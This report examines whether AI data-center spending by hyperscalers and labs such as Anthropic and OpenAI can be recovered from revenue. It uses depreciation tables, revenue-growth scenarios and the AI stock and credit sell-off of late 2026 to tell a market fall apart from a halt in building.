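# An AI investment bust and the compute it would leave stranded

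## What an AI investment bust is, and what it would leave behind

An AI investment bust is a sharp, lasting fall in spending on AI data centers that happens because expected revenue no longer justifies the spending. These data centers house the chips that train and run AI models, and companies commit money to them years before knowing what customers will pay for the output. Much of that money comes from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. These four are among the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, which fund data centers largely from the profits of their other businesses.

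According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), these four companies' capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Over twelve months, they had $62 billion in cash left after capital spending, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, although *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an expectation that AI investment will cool.

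### Price, building and use

*Is the AI industry in a bubble?* uses the standard definition of a bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed what long-term fundamentals justify. Prices, the rate of new building, and the use of hardware already installed all matter for the future of AI capability, and any of the three can fall without the others.

In earlier booms, investors' losses did not always leave the infrastructure unused. Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s lost fortunes, but nearly all the finished lines stayed in use because revenue still covered the running expenses, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explained in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Of the fiber laid in the American telecom boom of the 1990s, only a small single-digit percentage was in operation by 2001, according to The Business Times in *The AI frenzy gets a reality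 check*. Prices and building moved in opposite directions in October 2026, when an index of semiconductor shares fell 14% in a month, just after the quarter of record capital spending.

Whether a fall in building counts as a bust also depends on its cause. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because revenue was weak. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) recounts that chip shares fell worldwide in September 2026 after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development. If developers had then agreed to build less for safety's sake, that would not have been a bust in the sense used here either.

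### One dollar, from user to lender

AI revenue usually goes first to a frontier lab, a developer that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, so its accounts give the clearest view of how a lab spends that revenue. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. For every dollar of revenue, it spent about 55 cents on compute, the calculating capacity of chips, according to figures Tom's Hardware compiled in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, 15 cents went to serving paying customers, at most 4 to free access, and at least 36 to training, research and internal use. Partner fees and marketing, which are separate from compute, took roughly another 19 cents.

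The proportion of revenue spent on compute and infrastructure has stayed fairly steady. *Leading AI companies*, from the research organization Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) put its revenue for the same quarter at almost $17 billion, so Anthropic spent a little under 60 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue.

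Anthropic is exposed because its suppliers can hold it to its contracts even if its customers leave. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by consumption, and Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut usage or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic has also made at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments over a decade. Reuters, which saw an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* that Anthropic must pay about 80% of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware later added up the deals in the public version and reached $782–807 billion, but that total mixes minimum payments with caps and estimates, so it overstates what Anthropic must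 pay whatever happens.

Most of the lab's compute money goes to clouds. A hyperscaler that loses a large tenant has unsold capacity and a worse year, but it has advertising, retail or software profits to support it. A neocloud, a company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips, has much less to fall back on. It usually buys the chips with debt, and it owes interest whether or not the tenant pays. A contract that a lab cannot cancel protects the cloud only while the lab is solvent. But the clouds do have other customers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

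Nvidia, the main chipmaker, already has its money for the chips it has delivered, so in a bust it would ordinarily lose only future orders. But Nvidia now also finances its customers. The Business Times lists a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, a guarantee of up to $105 billion in leases on a campus for OpenAI, and an agreement to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, Nvidia could both lose orders and have to honor the guarantee.

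Lenders come last. Hyperscalers issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. Bondholders receive a fixed return however well AI does, and chips taken as security lose value quickly. Lenders can also cause trouble further up, because a neocloud that cannot borrow cannot order chips, even when users are paying more than ever. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reported that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, though one month's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

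### Training, experiments and inference

Labs use compute to try out research ideas (experiment compute), then to produce a model for release (training compute), and then to run the finished model to answer users or do tasks (inference). Researchers measure the first two in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* includes an estimate, based on media reports, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or final training runs. In a separate comparison of OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at all three.

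A lab can stop an experiment the same day because no customer is waiting for the result, but it loses revenue at once if it cuts inference for paying customers. Data center contracts take far longer to end. Anthropic's agreement with Google runs to July 2033 and its agreement with Amazon to April 2036, both with minimum payments. If Anthropic halted all its research tomorrow, it would free at least two-thirds of its compute but still owe Google and Amazon the same minimums. It would save cash mainly on contracts it can cancel. The largest of these is its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can end that deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

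AI companies would therefore probably respond to disappointing revenue first by moving chips from research to paying customers. The hardware would keep running, and research on better models would shrink before any data center closed. This only works while customers are waiting for capacity. Anthropic says demand exceeds its available compute, but a fall in demand would change that.

### Disappointing models or disappointing profits

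A bust could happen if models stop improving or prove less useful than buyers hoped. An interviewee in ITPro's *What might cause the 'AI bubble' to burst* imagines a few quarters of earnings reports in which large companies admit that their AI spending has not brought the productivity they expected, after which sentiment changes overnight. The Business Times cites a July 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 95% of organizations saw no measurable return after six months. That study is old for this field, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to almost $17 billion in a single quarter, which is hard to explain if customers find the product useless.

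Alternatively, models could keep improving while profits stay too low to pay for the data centers. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that generative AI might transform the economy without its developers earning enough from it. Competition could keep profits low. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available within a year, through models that anyone can run, so a lab would have only a short time to charge a premium for them. Higher costs could also reduce profits. In 2026 the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, which made borrowing for data centers more expensive.

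Timing also matters, and it ruined the telecom builders. They laid cable believing that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year, though Odlyzko pointed out at the time that it was only doubling. Doubling every year would be fast growth in most industries, but several cable companies still went bankrupt, and the survivors fell to a tenth or less of their peak value.

Nearly every later answer in this report depends on what causes the bust. If models have stopped improving, a larger training run improves them little, fewer people want to rent chips, and nobody trains the next model even when compute is very cheap. If only profits have disappointed, chips remain useful, and whoever buys or rents them at a discount gets more capability per dollar. If a bust comes soon, the revenue growth of 2026 fits disappointing profits better as the cause, though sales of today's models don't show how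 good the next ones will be. A bust that begins with disappointing profits could also stop models from improving, if labs cut experiments to save money.

### Would a bust cap capability or reprice the hardware?

One claim is that a bust would cap AI capability, because progress depends on growing compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. In their model, if research and development compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Larger training runs produce better models directly, and experiments lead to algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. A bust would constrain both. The result depends on treating experiment compute as the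 only input to algorithmic progress, leaving out researchers' labor, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues call contestable.

The rival claim is that a bust would mainly reprice hardware that continues to run. The money spent on existing chips is already gone, so an owner will keep a chip running as long as the rent exceeds its hourly cash operating cost, which excludes the purchase price and the debt behind it. Bankruptcy changes who owns the chip and what the next user pays. Such hardware is called stranded compute because it cannot earn back what it cost, whether it sits idle or runs at a lower price. Transformer raises the possibility that well-funded developers could buy this compute for "cents on the dollar" and speed up their own research.

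In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Todd adds that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so the effects of a spending cut might not appear for a couple of years. He grants that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow progress in capabilities a lot. He used to think it quite possible that shares could crash without much effect on building, but finds that less plausible now that debt pays for more of it.

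The weak point of the repricing claim is how long the leftover chips and buildings would stay useful. Alphabet puts about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which generally have a useful life of six years in its accounts, and the rest into data centers with lives of seven to 40 years, so the buildings would outlast the chips. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, told Transformer that AI data centers are poor at most other work and often stand too far from users to respond quickly. Distance seems a smaller problem than the chips' short life. According to figures a reader posted in reply, a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes roughly 530 milliseconds to begin an answer.

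Distance therefore matters little for most chatbot use. The chips' age matters more, because buyers of used AI chips would have a few years to profit from them, while buyers of bankrupt railways had decades.

The two claims can both be true, because one is about how fast compute grows and the other is about how much there is. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026. If building stopped entirely, developers could still run today's models and train new ones at about today's scale, but capacity would stop growing and then shrink as chips wore out. The disagreement is over how much further progress a fixed stock of compute would support, and for how long.

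Settling this question means first estimating whether AI revenue can pay for the data centers and, if it cannot, whether falling markets would halt construction. The next steps are to estimate how many chips would remain, what they could train, what an hour on them would cost, and how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow gains in capability. The answer also depends on which developers would carry on, because cheap compute produces new models only if someone has the money and the motive to train them.

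## Testing whether AI revenue can pay for the data centers

A company that buys a data center does not have to earn back the whole price in the first year. It spreads the cost over the equipment's useful life, the number of years it expects to use it, and counts one slice as an expense each year. Accountants call that slice depreciation. The owner must also pay for electricity, repairs and staff, and must earn a return for the people who supplied the money. If users pay an AI lab and not the data center's owner, only part of each dollar gets through. This gives a simple test:

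*Revenue needed per year = (depreciation + running costs + return on capital) ÷ share of each revenue dollar that reaches the data center*

### What the spending of 2026 requires

The usual figure of $725 billion for the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft dates from April. It matches the top of the companies' guidance as listed in 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*: $190 billion each for Alphabet and Microsoft, $145 billion for Meta and about $200 billion for Amazon. After the third quarter, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reported plans that add up to about $745 billion, so the April figure is now slightly low. But some of the spending is unrelated to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

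The test has to separate spending on buildings from spending on chips because the buildings last longer. Alphabet has said servers account for 60% of its total spending, according to Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex*. If the same share holds for all four companies, $435 billion goes to servers and $290 billion to buildings, power equipment and the rest.

The table uses a 12% return, which the research firm Gartner assumes investors require. It counts 55 cents of each dollar of AI revenue as going to compute, because Anthropic spent that share in the first half of 2026. The 20-year life for everything except servers and the running costs of $30 billion a year, about 4% of the outlay, are assumptions.

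| Yearly amount, in billions of dollars | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on servers | 72.5 | 145 |
| Depreciation on buildings and the rest | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Running costs | 30 | 30 |
| 12% return on $725 billion | 87 | 87 |
| Total the data centers must earn | 204 | 276.5 |
| Revenue needed from users, at 55 cents per dollar | 371 | 503 |

These figures apply only to the first year, because the return shrinks as the owner writes down the equipment. If the owner instead collected equal yearly payments that repaid the outlay plus 12%, users would have to pay about $320 billion or $450 billion a year.

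Halving the life of the servers raises the required revenue by about a third, because the other costs stay the same. The share of revenue that reaches the cloud company matters more. If it receives 30 cents of each dollar, the six-year figure rises from $371 billion to $680 billion. A cloud company that sells AI directly to businesses, with no lab in between, keeps far more of each dollar, so it needs correspondingly less revenue.

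All this revenue would pay for only a single year's purchases. If the four companies spent $725 billion every year and their servers lasted six years, by the sixth year they would own six years' worth of servers and need about $1.9 trillion a year from users. By then the life of a server would hardly affect total depreciation. A company that spends $435 billion on servers every year ends up recording $435 billion a year in depreciation whether they last three years or six, though with three-year servers it has half as many working.

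### How long the chips earn their keep

Investors and the hyperscalers have long argued over whether to depreciate chips over three years or six. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Depreciating it over four years adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses, while depreciating it over eight adds $5,000. The longer schedule therefore raises reported profits in the first four years, although the company paid the same price for the chip.

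Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, accuses the hyperscalers of doing this on a huge scale. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’* reports his argument that the companies spread the cost of Nvidia chips and servers over five or six years, while he puts the equipment's economic cycle at two or three. In November 2025, he estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. The companies had not yet announced their 2026 spending. Depreciating the 2026 servers alone over three years instead of six adds $72.5 billion a year, so if he is right about the chips' economic cycle, his total is probably too low by now.

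The companies generally lengthened their estimates of useful life from three or four years to five or six, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*. Meta moved to 5.5 years at the start of 2025, which added $2.6 billion to its earnings of $60.5 billion that year, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Amazon shortened its estimate from six years to five and took an extra $889 million of expense in nine months. Investors can't easily check the effect at other companies, because none of the large hyperscalers lists depreciation as its own line on the income statement. A new American accounting standard will require most companies to disclose it separately, but only from 2028.

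Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the hyperscalers' estimates of useful lives are unreasonable. He worries more about two features of American accounting rules. Companies need not divide an asset into parts with separate lives, and when they change an estimate, they adjust only future charges. Suppose a company buys a server for $60,000 and expects to use it for six years. After three years, $30,000 of the cost remains. If the company then decides that the server will last only one more year, it charges the whole $30,000 in that year instead of the planned $10,000, and its past profits stay as reported. If the hyperscalers' estimates are too long, their accounts could look healthy until the year they shorten those estimates.

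Defenders of the longer lives point to old chips that still earn money. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, thinks the rents for older chips are evidence against Burry's warning but leave a bigger question open. Nvidia has shown investors a chart in which AI hardware keeps much of its value well beyond five years.

Burry has answered both points, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He says Nvidia's chart shows the present value of forecast rental income over an assumed eight-year life, not actual resale prices. He attributes the firm rents to shortages of memory and power, and expects rents to drop once the shortages ease and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips arrive in volume.

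His precedent is the computer-leasing business of 1968. Leasing companies undercut IBM by spreading the cost of a machine over eight years, where IBM used four. They were right that the machines would keep working for years, but IBM then launched a better series, the System/370. Rents collapsed, and by 1970 leasing shares had fallen by roughly 80%.

The evidence from rents supports a useful life of more than three years, at least while the shortages last. It doesn't show that a chip earns as much in its sixth year as in its first, though most of these companies depreciate it by the same amount every year. It also doesn't show that buying the chip was a good idea. Rajgopal notes that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less on it than the cost of the capital used to buy it. Even if Burry is wrong to dispute the six-year life, users still have to pay $371 billion a year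 for the purchases of 2026.

### Why the published estimates are so far apart

Gartner has published the largest of the recent estimates. In IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), Gartner analyst Will Sommer says data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Gartner forecasts that they will receive at most $3.6 trillion.

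Much of the $4.9 trillion gap comes from how soon the spending has to be recovered. Gartner expects capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030*. The required revenue exceeds that total, so owners would apparently have to recover nearly all their spending by the end of 2030, including the cost of chips bought that year. Under the method in the table, they would have until 2035 to recover the cost of those chips.

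This example assumes $7 trillion of spending between 2026 and 2030, rising steadily from $1 trillion in the first year to $1.8 trillion in the last, and keeps the earlier assumptions about buildings, running costs and return. Data centers would then have to earn about $5 trillion by the end of 2030 if servers last six years, or about $6 trillion if they last three. Gartner forecasts $3.6 trillion, so the change of method leaves a smaller shortfall of about $1.4 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

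Gartner is also pessimistic about how much users' money gets through. UA.News gives up to 30% as the part of total AI revenue that would go toward data centers and chips, against Anthropic's 55 cents. Gartner's total includes software and services sold by companies that own little hardware, which would explain much of the difference. (UA.News applies the 30% to revenue of $4.4 trillion "by 2030". That would come to only $1.3 trillion, so the $4.4 trillion is probably the revenue of a single year.)

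The Business Times cites a figure of about $2.5 trillion a year to cover current and planned AI spending. It gives no method, but the figure is plausible, since the table's assumptions lead to the same result if the four companies spend about $930 billion a year for six years. The figure is far larger than $371 billion mainly because it covers many years of purchases.

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), the economist Servaas Storm argues that data center spending of $5 trillion over five years cannot pay off because customers won't pay enough for modest services, Chinese competition will push prices down, and the cost of running models is rising faster than revenue. The evidence from the year since is mixed. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that costs are rising faster than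 revenue, but it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI has won customers partly by cutting prices aggressively, which is broadly consistent with Storm's argument.

### What users pay today

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable. American prospectuses contain audited accounts for full years, though the quarters since then are usually unaudited. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that the prospectus lists third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. The prospectus also gives a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, and each company chooses how to calculate it, so it is less reliable than the quarterly revenue.

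OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and its figures come from leaks. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, while another report had put it at $70 billion. The $50 billion figure is much more plausible, because four quarters at $10 billion would total $40 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections.

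Together, the two labs have a revenue run rate of about $131 billion. The sum is rough because, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* notes, they have historically calculated revenue differently. The total is about 35% of the $371 billion that 2026 purchases require if servers last six years, and 26% of the $503 billion required if they last three.

But the labs probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta, for instance, rents none of its chips to outsiders and uses many of them to decide which advertisements people see. Any revenue those chips generate is counted as advertising revenue, and nobody outside Meta can separate it from the rest.

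Microsoft and Amazon are the only cloud providers that disclose AI revenue. The Business Times puts their combined run rate at $60–70 billion, compared with about $400 billion of combined capital spending in 2026. Amazon's total cloud sales rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Both businesses sell ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, so these figures don't measure AI revenue.

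### Counting each dollar once, and in the right year

The clouds' AI revenue includes what the labs pay them, so adding it to the labs' revenue counts some money twice and gives a misleadingly high total of about $200 billion. When a business pays Anthropic a dollar and Anthropic passes 55 cents to Amazon for compute, the two companies report $1.55 of revenue between them, although the business has spent only one dollar. The test can instead compare either users' payments with the $371–503 billion in the bottom row of the table, or the data centers' income with the $204–277 billion in the row above.

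Suppliers who invest in their own customers create a different distortion, usually called circular financing. If Nvidia puts $1 billion into OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on compute that runs on Nvidia's chips, the clouds and Nvidia can both report higher sales even though no user has paid anything. Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's leases requires no cash at first, but it lets the campus developer treat OpenAI as a safer tenant than it is, so the developer may build because Nvidia's credit backs the lease. If Nvidia has to honor its promise to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, CoreWeave will report revenue on chips that no outside customer wanted.

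Such deals have been growing for over a year. In October 2025, *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) described a plan for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. The Business Times now counts $30 billion of that as invested. The article also cited OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which averaged $60 billion a year when OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for all of 2025. More recently, technology companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD agreed to put a combined $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*. Anthropic buys computing systems from several of them.

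A lab's customers are real even if its suppliers have invested in it, so the test should measure how much of the lab's spending its users cover. OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so users paid for slightly under half of its costs and investors paid for the rest. Anthropic's users paid for about 97% of its operating costs in the same quarter. A cloud that rents to OpenAI is therefore paid partly with investors' money, and its AI revenue overstates what users are willing to pay. This is a small problem today for a cloud that rents to Anthropic, but it would become a large one if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing while its commitments, which The Business Times puts at nearly $900 billion, kept falling due.

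The timing of the spending also distorts the test, this time by making the industry look worse. Burry counts more than $400 billion of assets under construction at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities*. He complains that companies don't depreciate these assets until they enter service, which makes today's profits look better. But the assets don't earn anything yet either, so comparing 2026 revenue with 2026 spending includes money spent on data centers that aren't running yet.

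A fairer comparison uses hardware that is already running. The four companies spent a little over $400 billion in 2025. By the same method, covering that year's purchases would take about $205 billion a year from users if servers last six years, or $277 billion if they last three, plus whatever remains to be paid on older equipment. The two labs' $131 billion, from perhaps less than half of the compute, comes much closer to that. So far, the shortfall lies mostly in what the companies are building now and plan to build next.

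Those plans include costs that capital spending leaves out. Nine technology companies have disclosed $1.2 trillion of leases that have not started. Once the leases start, the companies will owe rent whether or not customers come. They also have $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments, but many of these will become capital spending when the chips arrive, so adding them to a spending forecast would count them twice.

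### How long the growth would have to last

The industry argues that revenue growth will close the gap. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of the same quarter a year earlier. If revenue keeps growing at anything like these rates, it will soon make up a shortfall of two-thirds.

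The time it takes to reach a target is the logarithm of the target divided by today's revenue, over the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Starting from the two labs' $131 billion:

| Revenue needed per year | Tripling every year | Doubling every year | Growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $371 billion (purchases of 2026, six-year servers) | 11 months | 18 months | 2.6 years |
| $503 billion (purchases of 2026, three-year servers) | 15 months | 23 months | 3.3 years |
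| $1.9 trillion (six years of purchases at $725 billion) | 2.5 years | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |

The 2026 purchases look affordable if growth continues at close to its current rate for another year or two, which is roughly when the hardware will be coming into use. The bottom row is much more demanding. If spending stays at $725 billion a year, the companies will reach their sixth year of purchases in 2031, and the labs' revenue would have to grow about 71% a year for five years to reach $1.9 trillion by then. If other users already pay as much as the two labs do, 49% a year would be enough. Spending is unlikely to stay flat, however. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the hyperscalers in 2027. If spending held steady at $1 trillion a year, revenue from the labs alone would have to grow about 83% a year.

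Recent growth has been well above these rates, but uneven. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a weak period for Anthropic's models, and expected growth to pick up again. October's run rate was 14% higher than September's, about the same pace as in the third quarter. Sustained for a year, that pace would still multiply revenue more than fourfold. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or November, just after its best quarter. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but they show the risk of projecting five years of growth from one good quarter.

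Buyers' plans are some evidence that AI revenue will keep growing. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a PYMNTS survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, conducted between May and July, before the sell-off. Of those executives, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. But the planned increases may be as small as 10%, and the labs would need their customers to raise spending by 50–80% every year, or would need to keep finding new ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX had total revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, $1.9 trillion a year would be about three-quarters of everything they take in.

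## Telling a market fall from a halt in building

If AI revenue needs several more years to catch up with spending, someone has to supply the money in the meantime. From October 2026, investors and lenders became less willing to do so, and AI shares and bonds fell steeply. Falling share and bond prices reduce future compute only if they lead a company to order fewer chips or stop work on a building, which can take months or never happen.

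### From the record of October 6 to December 4

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, and Nvidia's shares both reached records on October 6. CoreWeave was the first to fall sharply, after a chart of its rising bond yields spread on social media in mid-October. Investing News Network reports that the drop in CoreWeave's shares and bonds fed a worldwide sell-off in AI stocks.

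The falls grew in November. On November 5, two days after the American midterm elections, the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3% and the chipmaker AMD 17.3%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 17, and three days later Nvidia lost another 14% in one day. Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

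Anthropic's shares, sold at $83 in the offering, began trading on November 19 and reached $115.10 that day. On November 25 they fell to $73.85, 11% below the offer price. CNA (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, was briefly 20% below its record that morning. An index of chip shares was 43% below its June high, and CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%.

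Prices then recovered part of the loss. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports Anthropic shares at $110.76 on December 1 and Nvidia about 34% below its record. STL.News' *Stock Market Closing Report* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's December 3 close as 24,773, which is about 10% below its October peak.

The selling resumed on December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal fourth-quarter revenue targets. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). If those losses held to the close, Nvidia would end the week about 42% below its record and the Nasdaq about 12% below its own.

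### Share prices and the odds of a crash

Share prices react fastest but have the weakest connection to compute. The hyperscalers pay for data centers mostly from profits and borrowing, so a lower share price does not by itself cut construction funding. It hurts a company more if that company must sell new shares to stay in business.

Share prices can also fall while business improves. The server maker HPE raised its full-year revenue outlook in late November, and its shares dropped 16.3%. Dell raised its annual forecasts for the third time in 2026, and its shares were down 5.7% on the morning of November 25, though they closed slightly higher. Both companies' share prices already reflected expectations of very good results, so such falls are poor evidence about demand for servers.

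*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) gives some idea of how often booms like this one end in a crash. It is a response to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. It covers American share prices from 1926 to 2014 and lists 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and also beat the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, about 53%, the industry's shares crashed, defined as a fall of 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

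The crash rate rose with the size of the boom, from about 20% for industries that beat the market by 50 percentage points to about 80% for those that beat it by 150. But average returns after a boom were unremarkable, because many of the industries that did not crash kept rising. Selling every industry after it doubled would have avoided the crashes but missed those gains.

By this yardstick, the 43% fall in the chip index counts as a crash. Whether the chip boom belongs with the study's 40 cases depends on how far chip shares had outrun the market beforehand, and the index does not match the study's industry groups exactly. If it does belong, the fall is unsurprising, because about half of those booms ended in a crash. The study measures share returns and has no data on what the crashed industries went on to build, so it cannot show whether building tends to stop after a crash.

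The same test does not work for single companies such as Nvidia, which fell 47.5%, or CoreWeave, which in November was 73% below its high of June 2025. The crash rates, including the 53%, come from whole industries, and single shares move much more. If an industry's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 25% and one company's have 50%, a 40% fall is 1.6 standard deviations for the industry but only 0.8 for the company, so it happens to companies far more often. A company can also fall for reasons that its competitors do not share. A 40% fall in Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence of an industry crash than a 40% fall in the industry as a whole.

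### What lenders charge

Borrowing costs are more closely tied to building, especially at neoclouds. CoreWeave spent $14.5 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, about four times its revenue, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). It ended September with $4.1 billion in cash and expected $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months. Together these are less than it spent in the third quarter, so CoreWeave would have to slow its building quickly if nobody lent to it.

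CoreWeave's 2031 bonds pay 9.75% interest a year on their face value. When holders sell, the price drops, and a new buyer gets the same payments for less money. With about five years left, a bond like this yields 18% if its price falls to about 74 cents on the dollar. The higher yield raises the interest CoreWeave would have to offer on new bonds, but doesn't change its payments on bonds it has already sold.

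Credit default swaps measure the same worry more directly. A lender pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The premium on CoreWeave's debt was 1,135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around November 10, according to CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts*. Waters (2026), whose newsletter is openly pessimistic about the AI boom, gives a record of 1,314 for November 25. At that rate, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for a year cost about $1.3 million.

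A common approximation turns the premium into a chance of default:

*Yearly default rate ≈ premium ÷ (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)*

If lenders recover 40%, the usual assumption, the rate is 13.14% ÷ 0.6, or about 22% a year. The chance of default over five years is then 1 − e^(−5 × 0.22), or about 67%. Waters cites a model from S&P Global that gives 68%. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge more than they expect to lose. The estimate also falls to 56% if lenders are assumed to recover only 20%.

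Most of the yield on CoreWeave's bonds reflected the company's own risk rather than general interest rates. The American government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt, and CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 13 points more, almost exactly the swap premium.

The premiums on Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX also reached records on November 25. These records are hard to interpret without the levels, because a very safe borrower can still borrow cheaply when its premium is at a record.

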